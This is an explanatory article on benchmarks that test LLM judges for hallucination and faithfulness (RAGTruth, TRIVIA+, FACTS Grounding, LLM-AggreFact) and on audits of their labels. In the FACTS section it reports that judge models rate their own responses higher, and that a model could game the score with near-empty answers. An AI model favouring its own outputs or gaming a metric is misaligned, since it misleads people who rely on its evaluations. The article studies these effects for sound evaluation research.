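The newest results come from *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), which tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol and five decision models on 2,675 of RAGTruth's test responses, 943 of which contain a labelled error. The table shows GPT-6 Sol, the two best decision models and the two earlier detectors. The earlier detectors' false-alarm rates and balanced accuracies are estimates based on their published precision and recall, and the newer judges' F1 scores are calculated from their error rates.

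| Judge | Errors caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompted | 97.9% | about 60% | about 69% | 0.63 |
| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on RAGTruth | 80.7% | about 13% | about 84% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6 Sol, prompted | 94.1% | 28.8% | 82.7% | 0.76 |
| Jev | 79.4% | 14.4% | 82.5% | 0.77 |
| Perplexity Decider | 68.5% | 3.2% | 82.7% | 0.79 |

The last three have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but they aren't interchangeable. GPT-6 Sol misses one bad response in seventeen but wrongly flags more than a quarter of the good ones. Perplexity Decider almost never flags a good response but misses nearly a third of the bad ones. It cost 9 cents to run on the whole test, compared with $10.97 for GPT-6 Sol. The other three decision models scored between 64% and 76%.

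Surprisingly, a frontier judge from 2026 does no better here than a fine-tuned Llama 2. One likely reason is that the fine-tuned model was trained on labels from the same annotators who wrote the answer key. It could have learned their conventions, such as the rule about blank fields, and their tendency to miss certain errors.

The original annotators seem to have missed many errors. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project in which two reviewers rechecked 408 RAGTruth responses and raised the number of faulty spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then re-annotated 2,675 test responses themselves and found 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the original labels recorded. If that ratio holds for whole responses, the 943 bad ones become about 1,580, and some 640 of the 1,732 "good" responses contain an error. In principle, all of GPT-6 Sol's roughly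 500 false alarms could be real errors that the original annotators missed, but nobody has checked how many are. High agreement between annotators doesn't rule this out, because two people who overlook the same error also agree.

RAGTruth can show that a judge is poor, but it probably can't rank the good ones. Its original labels favour a judge that is as lenient as the annotators were. On corrected labels, GPT-6 Sol might score higher than Perplexity Decider.

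The advantage of training on RAGTruth also seems limited to RAGTruth. LettuceDetect, which marks individual words, was trained on RAGTruth's labels, according to *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). *RAGognizer* (2026) reports an AUROC for LettuceDetect of 0.92 on RAGTruth's questions but only 0.61 to 0.77 on three other question-answering sets. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored lower on RAGTruth (0.63) than on the other three sets (0.72 to 0.83).

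Even within RAGTruth, results depend on the task. The fine-tuned Llama 2 caught 91% of the business overviews that contained errors but only 55% of such summaries. In *SIRIN* (2026), small fine-tuned detectors had an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.82 on the questions and 0.62 to 0.63 on the summaries. A classifier that uses a language model's internal states reached 0.83 on the same summaries, so the errors in them are detectable.

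### TRIVIA+ and long documents

RAGTruth's sources are short. Its longest question-answering context has 2,800 characters, about a page of text, compared with 94,000 in TRIVIA+, which Chen and colleagues built at Amazon and published at the language-technology conference ACL in 2026.

The questions and documents come from five existing datasets: TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, CovidQA and DROP. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic over a paragraph. Errors are rare in ordinary responses, so the researchers looked for questions likely to produce them. They put the questions to a large commercial model, which they say they can't name for legal reasons, and compared each answer with the human-written reference answer. They kept a question only if the two answers had almost no words in common, scoring below 0.1 on the overlap measure ROUGE. Gemma 7B and Mixtral 8x7B then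 answered the same questions.

Even after this selection, only 18.4% of the commercial model's answers were unfaithful, compared with 41.2% for Gemma and 42.6% for Mixtral. Many of the low-overlap answers were presumably right but worded differently from the reference. The finished set has 1,123 unfaithful answers, about 60% of them from DROP.

The filter probably affects what kinds of errors TRIVIA+ contains. It tends to remove correct answers with one invented detail, because they share many words with the reference, and to keep answers that are simply wrong. The published detection rates are consistent with a test set of 197 answers that contradict the document and 27 whose worst fault is an unsupported addition. In RAGTruth, unsupported additions are more common than contradictions.

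Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may leave out subtle errors. They report that detectors' AUROC hardly differs between answers with overlap below 0.01 and those between 0.01 and 0.1. But both groups passed the filter, so the comparison can't show how detectors would do on answers it excluded.

Annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (for remarks such as "this answer is based on the article"). Even after two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, but when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For the first third of the data, the researchers therefore started with two annotators per sentence, added two more if those disagreed, and added another two if there was still no clear majority. They then used a statistical model to find the least reliable annotators, dropped them, and had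 three of the others label each remaining sample.

The table gives results for the prompted judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet), two variations on its prompt, and a fine-tuned Mistral 7B. The few-shot prompt adds three worked examples, and the optimised prompt is a rewrite by Anthropic's prompt-improvement tool. "Short" documents are under 1,000 characters and "long" documents are over 5,000.

| Judge | Errors caught | Flags that are right | F1, short | F1, long | Fall | Fall expected from rarer errors |
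|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | 82% | 60% | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Few-shot | 85% | 59% | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Optimised prompt | 83% | 56% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned | 77% | 58% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

Here the fine-tuned model has no overall advantage over the prompted judge. Chen and colleagues attribute this to better language models and a better prompt. The amount of training data probably matters too, since Niu and colleagues fine-tuned on about 15,000 responses, while TRIVIA+ provides about 2,000.

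Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors get much worse on long documents, but for the prompted judge the numbers don't support this. In TRIVIA+, 40.0% of the answers based on short documents are unfaithful, compared with 27.8% of those based on long ones, and F1 falls when errors are rarer. For a judge that catches a share *t* of errors and has a false-alarm rate *f*,

$$F_1=\frac{2t\pi}{t\pi+f(1-\pi)+\pi}$$

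Over the whole test set, the prompted judge has *t* = 0.82 and *f* = 0.29. If these rates were the same at every length, its F1 would be 0.73 on short documents and 0.64 on long ones, which is the same 0.09 drop as the one observed.

The fine-tuned model's fall is more than twice what rarer errors alone would produce, so it does seem to struggle with long documents. This may be partly because the researchers left out the longest 16% of its training examples. The optimised prompt also lost more than expected. The samples are small, though. The test set has 645 answers, and if it resembles the full dataset, only about 55 answers are unfaithful and come with a long document.

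Length can also stop a detector from running. ReDeEP, which uses a model's attention patterns, ran out of memory on 14% to 22% of the test answers.

### When the judges score other models

RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ use human labels to score judges, whereas Google's FACTS Grounding, which began in 2024, uses judges to score other models. Each of its 1,719 prompts contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and a request that calls for a long answer. Nobody labels the answers by hand, so any error the judges make directly affects a model's score.

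Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, chose instructions for the first judges by testing seven prompts on each of three models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using 402 responses with human labels. About one in seven responses was ungrounded, meaning it had at least one unsupported claim, so a judge that accepted every response would have been right more than 80% of the time. To avoid rewarding such a judge, the researchers picked the prompt with the highest macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 for grounded responses and the F1 for ungrounded ones.

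The wording of the prompt greatly affected how many ungrounded responses the judges accepted. When the prompt asked for one verdict on the whole response, Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 95% of the ungrounded responses and GPT-4o accepted 94%. When another prompt asked them to label each sentence and quote the supporting text, the shares fell to 56% and 32%. With a further prompt that added a double-check, GPT-4o accepted 18%, but it also rejected 39% of the grounded responses.

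The leaderboard averages the verdicts of several judges because models tend to rate their own responses higher and some judges are stricter than others. Jacovi and colleagues found that models raised the scores of their own responses by an average of 3.23%. On the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 69% of the responses from OpenAI's o1-preview as fully grounded, while GPT-4o rated 50% as fully grounded. Averaging reduces the effect of one judge's bias towards its own responses, but it doesn't catch errors that all the judges miss.

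The judges decide separately whether a response answers the request at all. Without this check, a model could score well by saying almost nothing, for example that a company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". Disqualifying responses that failed the check lowered scores by 1% to 5%.

In December 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues replaced all three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt (*The FACTS Leaderboard*). They chose the two new judges by macro-F1 on another 320 human-labeled responses. The three older judges were also tested on these responses, using the first version's prompt. The published precision and recall imply the following rates.

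| Judge | Ungrounded caught, first set | Grounded rejected, first set | Ungrounded caught, second set | Grounded rejected, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 44% | 5% | 15% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 17% | 29% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 11% | 28% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | – | – | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | – | – | 68% | 27% |

The old judges did much worse on the second set than on the first. Some decline is normal because the first figures come from the best of seven prompts, which was chosen using the same responses it was scored on. But that is unlikely to explain a drop from 68% to 29%. The second set may contain harder errors, perhaps because newer models wrote the responses. The new judges catch errors at close to the rates the old ones appeared to reach a year earlier, but they reject more good responses.

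These rates also show how the judges' errors affect the leaderboard. On average, the two new judges accept 78% of grounded responses and 42% of ungrounded ones. If *x* is the share of a model's responses that are really grounded, its score before any disqualifications will be about

$$y=0.78\,x+0.42\,(1-x)=0.42+0.36\,x$$

A perfect model would score 78%. Two models with true rates of 80% and 90% would score about 71% and 74%, and the leaderboard's margin of error is around two points for most models. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the published table for this task with 74.2%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%.

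The formula also implies that no model can score much below 42%, yet OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and o4-mini 29.3%. Disqualified answers probably account for a few of the missing points. As for the rest, either the rates are well off, which is possible because the second set contains only 68 ungrounded responses, or the judges are harsher on these models than on those in the validation set. The second explanation is plausible because a response with five unsupported claims gives a judge five chances to notice one, so judges should catch more of the bad responses from a model that makes many errors per response. The true gap between such a model and one that makes few errors would then be smaller than the formula suggests.

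### The cost of natural errors

Good models make few errors. GPT-4 hallucinated in only 48 of its 989 answers in RAGTruth. At that rate, annotators would have to read more than 10,000 answers to collect 500 with hallucinations, and Niu and colleagues' procedure requires each answer to be read twice.

Weaker models make errors more often, so most of the errors in the data come from them. The four open models in RAGTruth produced 89% of its hallucinated responses, and Gemma and Mixtral produced about 83% of the unfaithful answers in TRIVIA+. A judge's score on either benchmark therefore mostly measures how well it catches the mistakes of small or old open models.

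Different models also tend to hallucinate on different tasks. Mistral 7B hallucinated in 65% of its news summaries and 38% of its answers to questions, while Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 46% of its summaries and 52% of its answers. Business overviews made up 71% of GPT-4's hallucinated responses. A detector that is weak on summaries would therefore score lower on a benchmark made from Mistral 7B's responses than on one made from GPT-4's.

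The six models that wrote RAGTruth's responses all date from 2023, so its scores don't show how well a judge would catch the errors of a model released this year. Synthetic errors can also go out of date, but researchers can generate new ones in days, while a new set of natural errors needs another round of annotation.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) proposes reusing existing human annotations to help a judge, FaithJudge, check new models' responses. For each response, FaithJudge is given the errors that annotators found in other models' responses to the same document. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators more closely than existing automatic methods did. But the method only works for documents that people have already annotated, and the examples may not help with errors that earlier models never made.

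## What does a score on LLM-AggreFact measure?

LLM-AggreFact combines RAGTruth, which covers only three kinds of text, with ten other datasets of human-labelled claims. A judge's score is its average balanced accuracy over the eleven. The best judges had reached about 79.5% by November 2026, up from GPT-4's 75.3% in 2024, but about a quarter of that apparent gain comes from adding RAGTruth, which is fairly easy for most judges. Scores also vary widely between datasets. The leaders score around 90% on three of them and 60% on ExpertQA, probably more because of problems with its labels than with the judges. A gap of less than a point between two judges' averages means very little.

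### The eleven datasets

Each item in the benchmark consists of one or more documents, a claim, and a label for whether the documents support the claim. *MiniCheck* introduced the benchmark in 2024 with ten datasets, and the benchmark's maintainers later added RAGTruth. The test data now has 29,320 claims.

| Dataset | Claims and documents | Test claims | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Sentences from answers, news summaries and business overviews, with their sources | 16,371 | 8% |
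| ExpertQA | Sentences from AI answers to specialists' questions, with cited or retrieved web text | 3,702 | 20% |
| LFQA | Sentences from AI answers to "Explain Like I'm Five" questions, with the documents supplied | 1,911 | 41% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning, with Wikipedia paragraphs | 1,710 | 77% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Atomic facts from AI answers, with retrieved text | 1,566 | 76% |
| ClaimVerify | Sentences from four AI search engines, with the pages they cite | 1,088 | 27% |
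| TofuEval-MeetB | Sentences from summaries of city council meetings | 772 | 19% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | Sentences from summaries of broadcast interviews | 726 | 24% |
| AggreFact-CNN | Whole summaries of news articles | 558 | 10% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence summaries of news articles | 558 | 49% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia statements written by people, with the pages they cite | 358 | 69% |

Most claims in LLM-AggreFact are single sentences. AggreFact-CNN has no labels for individual sentences, as Godbole and Jia (2025) point out in *Verify with Caution*, so each of its claims is a whole summary, 3.2 sentences long on average.

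The original datasets used various labels, such as "partially supported", "refuted" and "irrelevant". Tang, Laban and Durrett merged every label except full support into "unsupported".

If a claim comes with several documents, the judge checks it against each one separately, and the claim counts as supported if any single document supports all of it. This gives the judge more chances to accept an unsupported claim. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of unsupported claims when it sees one document, it would accept 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) with five documents, assuming its errors are independent. ExpertQA avoids this by joining the documents for each claim into one text.

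For judges that return a number, the benchmark sets the cut-off at the midpoint of the range, usually 0.5, on every dataset. The choice of cut-off can change a score a lot. SummaC-CV, an older fact-checker, scored 62.1% at the midpoint but 71.3% when Tang, Laban and Durrett chose a cut-off for each dataset using separate validation data. The same change raised their own best model's score only from 74.7% to 75.1%. The maintainers of LLM-AggreFact recommend trying other cut-offs in practice, though they say frontier models gain little from this.

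Tang, Laban and Durrett left out HaluEval and a similar dataset, SummEdits, because they wanted errors that models make without being told to. They also left out FActScore, a set of machine-written biographies, because its annotators could have checked facts against different articles from the ones a judge would get, so many of its labels looked wrong for this task. They kept ExpertQA, though it may have a similar problem.

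### Small datasets carry a lot of weight

For dataset *k*, let *a*<sub>k</sub> be the share of supported claims that the judge accepts and *c*<sub>k</sub> the share of unsupported claims that it catches. The score is

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{11}\sum_{k=1}^{11}\frac{a_k+c_k}{2}$$

The model page for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, a specialised fact-checker, includes a short script that does this calculation.

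Each of the 11 datasets counts equally toward the score, whatever its size. RAGTruth has 56% of the test claims and WiCE has 1.2%, so a WiCE claim has on average about 46 times the weight of a RAGTruth claim. Within each dataset, supported and unsupported claims each count for half, which makes the weights even more uneven. AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims together count for as much as RAGTruth's 15,102 supported ones. Catching one more of the 57 raises a judge's overall score by 100 / (2 × 11 × 57), or 0.08 points.

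Other ways of averaging can produce a different winner. Hobbs and Hinson tested GauntletScore, a system their company sells, which combines two commercial decision models with a frontier judge. They published error rates on each dataset for GauntletScore and for the two decision models alone. Readers can use these rates to calculate what each would score if the benchmark treated all 29,320 claims as a single dataset.

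| Judge | Official score | Balanced accuracy, all claims together | Plain accuracy, all claims together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5% | 82.5% | 82.3% |
| Decision model A | 77.9% | 81.9% | 86.3% |
| Decision model B | 77.3% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| Accepting every claim | 50.0% | 50.0% | 77.9% |

GauntletScore clearly leads on the official score. When all the claims are pooled, decision model B is narrowly ahead on balanced accuracy, and both decision models are about four points ahead on plain accuracy. This is mostly because of RAGTruth, which contains two-thirds of all the supported claims. The decision models accept nearly 93% of the supported claims in RAGTruth, compared with 85% for GauntletScore.

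The official method suits a benchmark meant to cover many kinds of text, since RAGTruth would otherwise dominate the result. But someone who needs a judge for meeting summaries would learn more from the TofuEval-MeetB score than from the average.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table below combines *MiniCheck*'s results from 2024, the leaderboard scores reproduced in *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025), and the scores that Hobbs and Hinson read from the leaderboard in November 2026. The judge in the last column, nimble-v4-max, is a decision model from Bespoke Labs. The bottom row is calculated from the scores above it.

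| Dataset | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | – | 84.3 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| REVEAL | 87.8 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| LFQA | 83.1 | 83.6 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| WiCE | 80.4 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | 79.9 | 79.8 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| FactCheck-GPT | 79.9 | 77.5 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| AggreFact-XSum | 76.5 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| ClaimVerify | 67.6 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
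| TofuEval-MediaS | 71.4 | 71.4 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | 66.7 | 68.1 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| ExpertQA | 59.2 | 59.6 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| **Published average** | 75.3 | 75.9 | 77.4 | 79.5 |
| **Average without RAGTruth** | 75.3 | 75.1 | 76.8 | 78.4 |

GPT-4's 75.3% in *MiniCheck* isn't strictly comparable with the other published averages because it covers only ten datasets. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus has the same scores on those ten datasets in *MiniCheck* and *HalluGuard*, but its average rose from 74.1% to 74.8% because *HalluGuard* also includes its 81.8% on RAGTruth. Godbole and Jia give 76.2% for the same version of GPT-4, which is what one would expect if it scored about 86% on RAGTruth.

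On the ten original datasets, GPT-4o scores slightly lower than GPT-4. The gain from GPT-4 to nimble-v4-max is 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 in the published averages. Two-thirds of that gain comes from ClaimVerify, WiCE and LFQA. Scores on AggreFact-CNN and ExpertQA have barely changed.

Four more decision models follow nimble-v4-max on the leaderboard: Clef (79.0%), Decider v1.2 and Jev (both 78.7%), and d1-ultra (78.5%). GauntletScore's 79.51% would put it just above these four. Hobbs and Hinson measured that score themselves, but they froze the system before the test, ran every claim once, and published the predictions so that others can check the score. Nobody outside the company can rerun the system, because its code and prompts are secret.

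### Why judges are stuck near 60% on ExpertQA

Judges do best on REVEAL, LFQA and RAGTruth, each of which has a feature that may make it easier. REVEAL's documents average about 100 words and its claims 11, so the judge has little to search or check. Some of LFQA's answers came from models that were given randomly chosen documents, and a claim is presumably easy to reject when the document is about something else. On RAGTruth, the judge checks one sentence at a time. Jev scores 87.0% this way, compared with 82.5% in the test described earlier, where it judged whole responses.

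Short documents can't be the whole explanation, though. FactCheck-GPT's documents are as short as REVEAL's, but nimble-v4-max scores only 80% on it. The same judge scores 87% on WiCE, whose documents average nearly 1,700 words.

None of the leading judges scores above 61% on ExpertQA, though its documents are of moderate length, about 500 words. The judges both reject supported claims and accept unsupported ones. Hobbs and Hinson's decision model A accepts 70% of the supported claims and catches 51% of the unsupported ones, compared with 93% and 79% on RAGTruth. Godbole and Jia found that GPT-4 accepted 68% of the supported claims in ExpertQA's validation data and caught 53% of the unsupported ones. For Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B the two figures were nearly reversed, so it had about the same balanced accuracy as GPT-4.

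One might expect this to be a problem of expertise, because the questions come from fields such as medicine, law and engineering. But newer models know much more about these fields than GPT-4 did, and they have gained about one point. Several other fixes have also failed:

- Tang, Laban and Durrett had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they made sense out of context. This changed 47% of ExpertQA's claims but only raised GPT-4's score from 59.2% to 60.1%.
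- Splitting each claim into atomic facts gave GPT-4 59.6%.
- Tuning the cut-off for ExpertQA slightly lowered the score of the best MiniCheck model, from 59.0% to 58.6%.

Even training on ExpertQA's own labels hardly helps. Li, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionBench*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on a mixture of four datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. The model's error rate fell from 34.3% to 18.0% on the data behind ClaimVerify and from 26.2% to 16.0% on LFQA. On ExpertQA it fell only from 42.5% to 38.7%, even though the mixture contained twice as many training examples from ExpertQA as from LFQA. If the ExpertQA annotators had simply been unusually strict or lenient, the model should have been able to learn that from over 4,000 examples.

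The labeling process offers a better explanation. For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited about 500 people with formal education and at least three years' work experience in one of 32 fields. These experts wrote questions from their own work, and six AI systems answered with citations. Each expert then went through the answers to their own questions sentence by sentence, rating whether the evidence supported each sentence. In the same session, they also rated whether the sentence was true and relevant, and whether the source was reliable.

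An expert could follow a link and read the whole web page, while a judge sees only the text in the dataset. Li, Yue and colleagues examined more than 300 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 26.8% of them to this kind of mismatch. That figure covers all seven datasets in their benchmark, so the share for ExpertQA may differ. An expert who knew that a sentence was true may also have been quick to call it supported. In either case, judges would flag many claims that the experts had passed.

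Some evidence supports the labels. Malaviya and colleagues checked answers to 60 engineering questions and 60 medical questions, and agreed with the experts more than 85% of the time on most of the ratings. But they were marking whether they agreed with existing labels, which makes agreement more likely than labelling the claims from scratch would. And when Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) re-examined 100 ExpertQA claims in *Verifying the Verifiers*, half of them labelled unsupported, they judged only 29 to be unsupported and 14 to be ambiguous.

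So the 60% probably reflects ExpertQA more than the judges' ability. Judges consistently beat 50%, so the labels contain some information, but much of what the experts based them on seems to be missing from the text. Specialists could test this by relabeling the claims while seeing only the dataset's text. Until then, a judge that gets 62% on ExpertQA isn't obviously better than one that gets 58%.

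### How big a difference has to be

To see how much GauntletScore's result depended on the particular test claims, Hobbs and Hinson resampled the claims within each dataset 10,000 times. This gave a 95% confidence interval of 78.47% to 80.53%.

Two points is a wide interval for a test with 29,320 claims. The weighting explains why. If *n*<sub>k</sub> and *m*<sub>k</sub> are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in dataset *k*, the standard error of the score is approximately

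$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{22}\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{11}\left(\frac{a_k(1-a_k)}{n_k}+\frac{c_k(1-c_k)}{m_k}\right)}$$

GauntletScore's published rates give a standard error of 0.52 points, or a 95% interval of about ±1.0, which matches the resampling. AggreFact-CNN's 57 unsupported claims contribute about a third of the variance, while all of RAGTruth contributes 0.6%. Doubling the size of RAGTruth would therefore barely improve the benchmark's precision, but adding a few hundred faulty news summaries would improve it a lot.

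Both methods treat the claims as independent, but claims from the same response share a document and a writer, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Two judges tested on the same claims tend to get the same ones wrong, so the difference between their scores is usually less uncertain than their separate intervals would suggest. GauntletScore leads decision model A by 1.66 points, with an interval of 0.80 to 2.53, or about ±0.9. This margin of error is relatively narrow because decision model A is one of GauntletScore's components. If two judges had similar scores but unrelated errors, the margin of error would be about ±1.5. Most pairs should fall between these two values.

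The five leading decision models score within one point of each other, so their order on the leaderboard means little. The 3.5-point gap between nimble-v4-max and GPT-4o is almost certainly real.

GauntletScore leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, less than correctly judging a single unsupported claim in AggreFact-CNN adds to the average. GauntletScore scores 76.5% on that dataset and nimble-v4-max scores 67.6%. Without AggreFact-CNN, GauntletScore would average 79.8% and nimble-v4-max 80.6%, and GauntletScore would trail all five leading decision models, some of them only narrowly.

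GauntletScore's result on AggreFact-CNN may still reflect a real strength. It caught 33 of the 57 faulty summaries, while decision model A caught 21. Hobbs and Hinson attribute much of the difference to GauntletScore's checking summaries one sentence at a time. Bespoke Labs also tells users of its fact-checker to split longer claims into sentences, but its own test script doesn't split the summaries. Splitting doesn't always help. When Tang, Laban and Durrett split claims into atomic facts, GPT-4's score on AggreFact-CNN rose from 66.7% to 70.1%, but the score of their best MiniCheck model fell from 69.9% to 65.9%.

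Judges with similar scores can also disagree about which claims are wrong. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 with Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on the validation data, treating RAGTruth as four separate datasets. On five of the resulting fourteen datasets, the two judges agreed on fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged. A developer looking for a model's weaknesses could therefore get quite different lists from the two judges.

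The score also doesn't show whether a judge overrates or underrates other models. On TofuEval-MediaS, GPT-4 and a small MiniCheck model had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 underestimated the room for improvement in the summaries by 12.3 points, while the MiniCheck model overestimated it by 11.2.

### What the benchmark leaves out

LLM-AggreFact tests only faithfulness, and its maintainers explicitly exclude the question of whether models get facts right from memory.

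The benchmark also contains few claims, if any, that require a judge to combine distant pieces of evidence. *MiniCheck* acknowledges that its datasets don't require reasoning across several documents or widely separated passages. A research assistant that draws on ten reports would produce many such claims, and a good LLM-AggreFact score is weak evidence that a judge could check them.

Godbole and Jia found that splitting even a single document into pieces can change a fact-checker's verdicts. They had Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B read long documents in pieces of about 500 words, as smaller fact-checkers have to, and accept a claim if any piece supported it. The model accepted about 6% fewer claims than when it read the documents whole. The effect was strongest for claims whose wording matched several pieces. On eight of eleven datasets, more than 10% of the verdicts on such claims switched from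 supported to unsupported.

All the claims are in English. In 2024, Tang, Laban and Durrett knew of no comparable human-labelled dataset in another language.

The text is also getting old. The AggreFact summaries come from specialised summarisation systems, and the rest of the model-written text dates from 2024 or earlier. The test labels have been public for just as long. Bespoke Labs kept the benchmark's data sources and error types out of the training data for its 7B fact-checker. But Hobbs and Hinson can't rule out that the commercial models in GauntletScore were trained on the labels, and they point out that the same is true of every system on the leaderboard.

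## How far can the benchmarks' own labels be trusted?

A judge's score is the share of its verdicts that match the answer key, so a wrong label lowers the score of any judge that gets the claim right. Audits of fact-checking datasets have found wrong labels on roughly 6% to 21% of the claims they sampled, and the broadest audit found that another 9% had no clear answer. On that audit's figures, a judge that made no mistakes would score about 89%. Judges that score in the high 70s are therefore probably more accurate than their scores, though label errors are unlikely to explain the whole gap between those scores and 100%. Most of the corrections began with a language model's verdict that differed from the label, so they may favour judges whose verdicts resemble that model's.

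### An audit of fourteen datasets

Seo and colleagues, whose re-examination of ExpertQA cast doubt on many of its "unsupported" labels, checked the other ten datasets in LLM-AggreFact the same way and added three harder ones: SciFact (scientific claims), Hover (claims that need facts from several Wikipedia articles) and CoverBench (claims about tables and other complex material). A language model first discarded about 42% of the candidate claims because nobody could check them out of context. One example was "This is not considered overpopulation". A second filter dropped claims that only repeated the document, leaving 1,749 claims, half labelled supported and half unsupported.

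Checking a claim carefully took about four minutes, so the researchers used models to find suspicious labels. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B each gave a verdict on every claim and explained it. At least one of the four disagreed with the label on 40% of the claims. Three more judges, all GPT-4o mini, then screened the explanations. One checked whether the explanation covered every part of the claim, another whether the reasoning led to the verdict, and the third whether each step was justified. For 344 claims, at least one explanation that disagreed with the label passed all three checks.

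Two people from a team of five authors read each of these explanations and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. When neither saw anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both accepted the reasoning, and the model's verdict as wrong if both rejected it. They classed all other cases as ambiguous. The two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the claims at first, and the team rechecked the cases where one of them might have made a careless mistake.

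In the end, 117 claims were mislabelled (6.7% of the 1,749), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and the model was wrong about the other 68. So one in five of the explanations that three AI judges had accepted was wrong. In one of them, a council meeting ends with "motion carries", and o3-mini accepted a claim that the vote was unanimous.

The researchers sorted the ambiguous claims into four kinds, with 2.5% left over.

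| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Document | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Calls him Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | A betting company deleted a tweet and said it was a joke and meant no offence | The company apologised |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ |
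| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives an average weight of 197.9 pounds | The average is "around 198 pounds" |

Few readers would object to the last claim. But whether deleting a joke amounts to an apology depends on interpretation, and adding more annotators would not settle it.

Most of the corrections, at least 69 of 117 by the published counts, changed a label from unsupported to supported. The change was largest in AggreFact-CNN, the set of whole news summaries, where the number of unsupported summaries fell from 47 to 21 after the corrections and the removal of ambiguous cases. If the 57 unsupported summaries in LLM-AggreFact's test data, which weigh heavily on the overall score, resemble the audited sample, only about 25 of them are clearly faulty.

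However, some of these corrections may reflect a looser standard. The four models' instructions allowed a claim to pass if the document "strongly implied" it, and the human readers also accepted implied support. Under a stricter rule, some of the original labels would have been right.

### How the corrections changed the ranking

Seo and colleagues scored nine judges by macro-F1 before and after the clean-up. The table shows six of them. "R1" marks models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

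| Judge | Original labels | Cleaned labels | Rank | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 1 → 1 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 2 → 5 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 3 → 2 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 4 → 3 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 5 → 4 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 | 67.2 | 9 → 9 | 13.5 |

MiniCheck-7B, the specialised fact-checker from Bespoke Labs, started 0.7 points ahead of OpenAI's o1 and finished 4.2 points behind.

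In the last column, most of these models do far worse than guessing, and the small Llama beats o1. Seo and colleagues suggest that this is because the source datasets label ambiguous cases differently, but the way the claims were selected probably explains more. A claim entered this group only if at least one of the four models had disputed its label, so any judge that reasons like those four was bound to be marked wrong on it. MiniCheck-7B agreed with the original labels more often, so its score had less to gain when the researchers removed those claims.

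The prompt also matters. The general-purpose models in the ranking received the same prompt as the four models that had flagged the suspicious labels, while MiniCheck-7B takes none. With that prompt, o1 classified about 86% of the ambiguous claims as supported. With a stricter prompt that allowed no missing information and included nine worked examples, the share fell to 60%, close to MiniCheck-7B's 56%. Part of o1's lead may therefore come from sharing a lenient prompt with the models whose flags led to the corrections.

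### The highest score a judge could get

Suppose a perfect judge takes a test in which 6.7% of the labels are wrong and 9.1% are ambiguous. It loses every mislabelled claim. If the label on an ambiguous claim is as good as a coin toss, it loses half of those too:

$$1-0.067-\frac{0.091}{2}\approx 0.89$$

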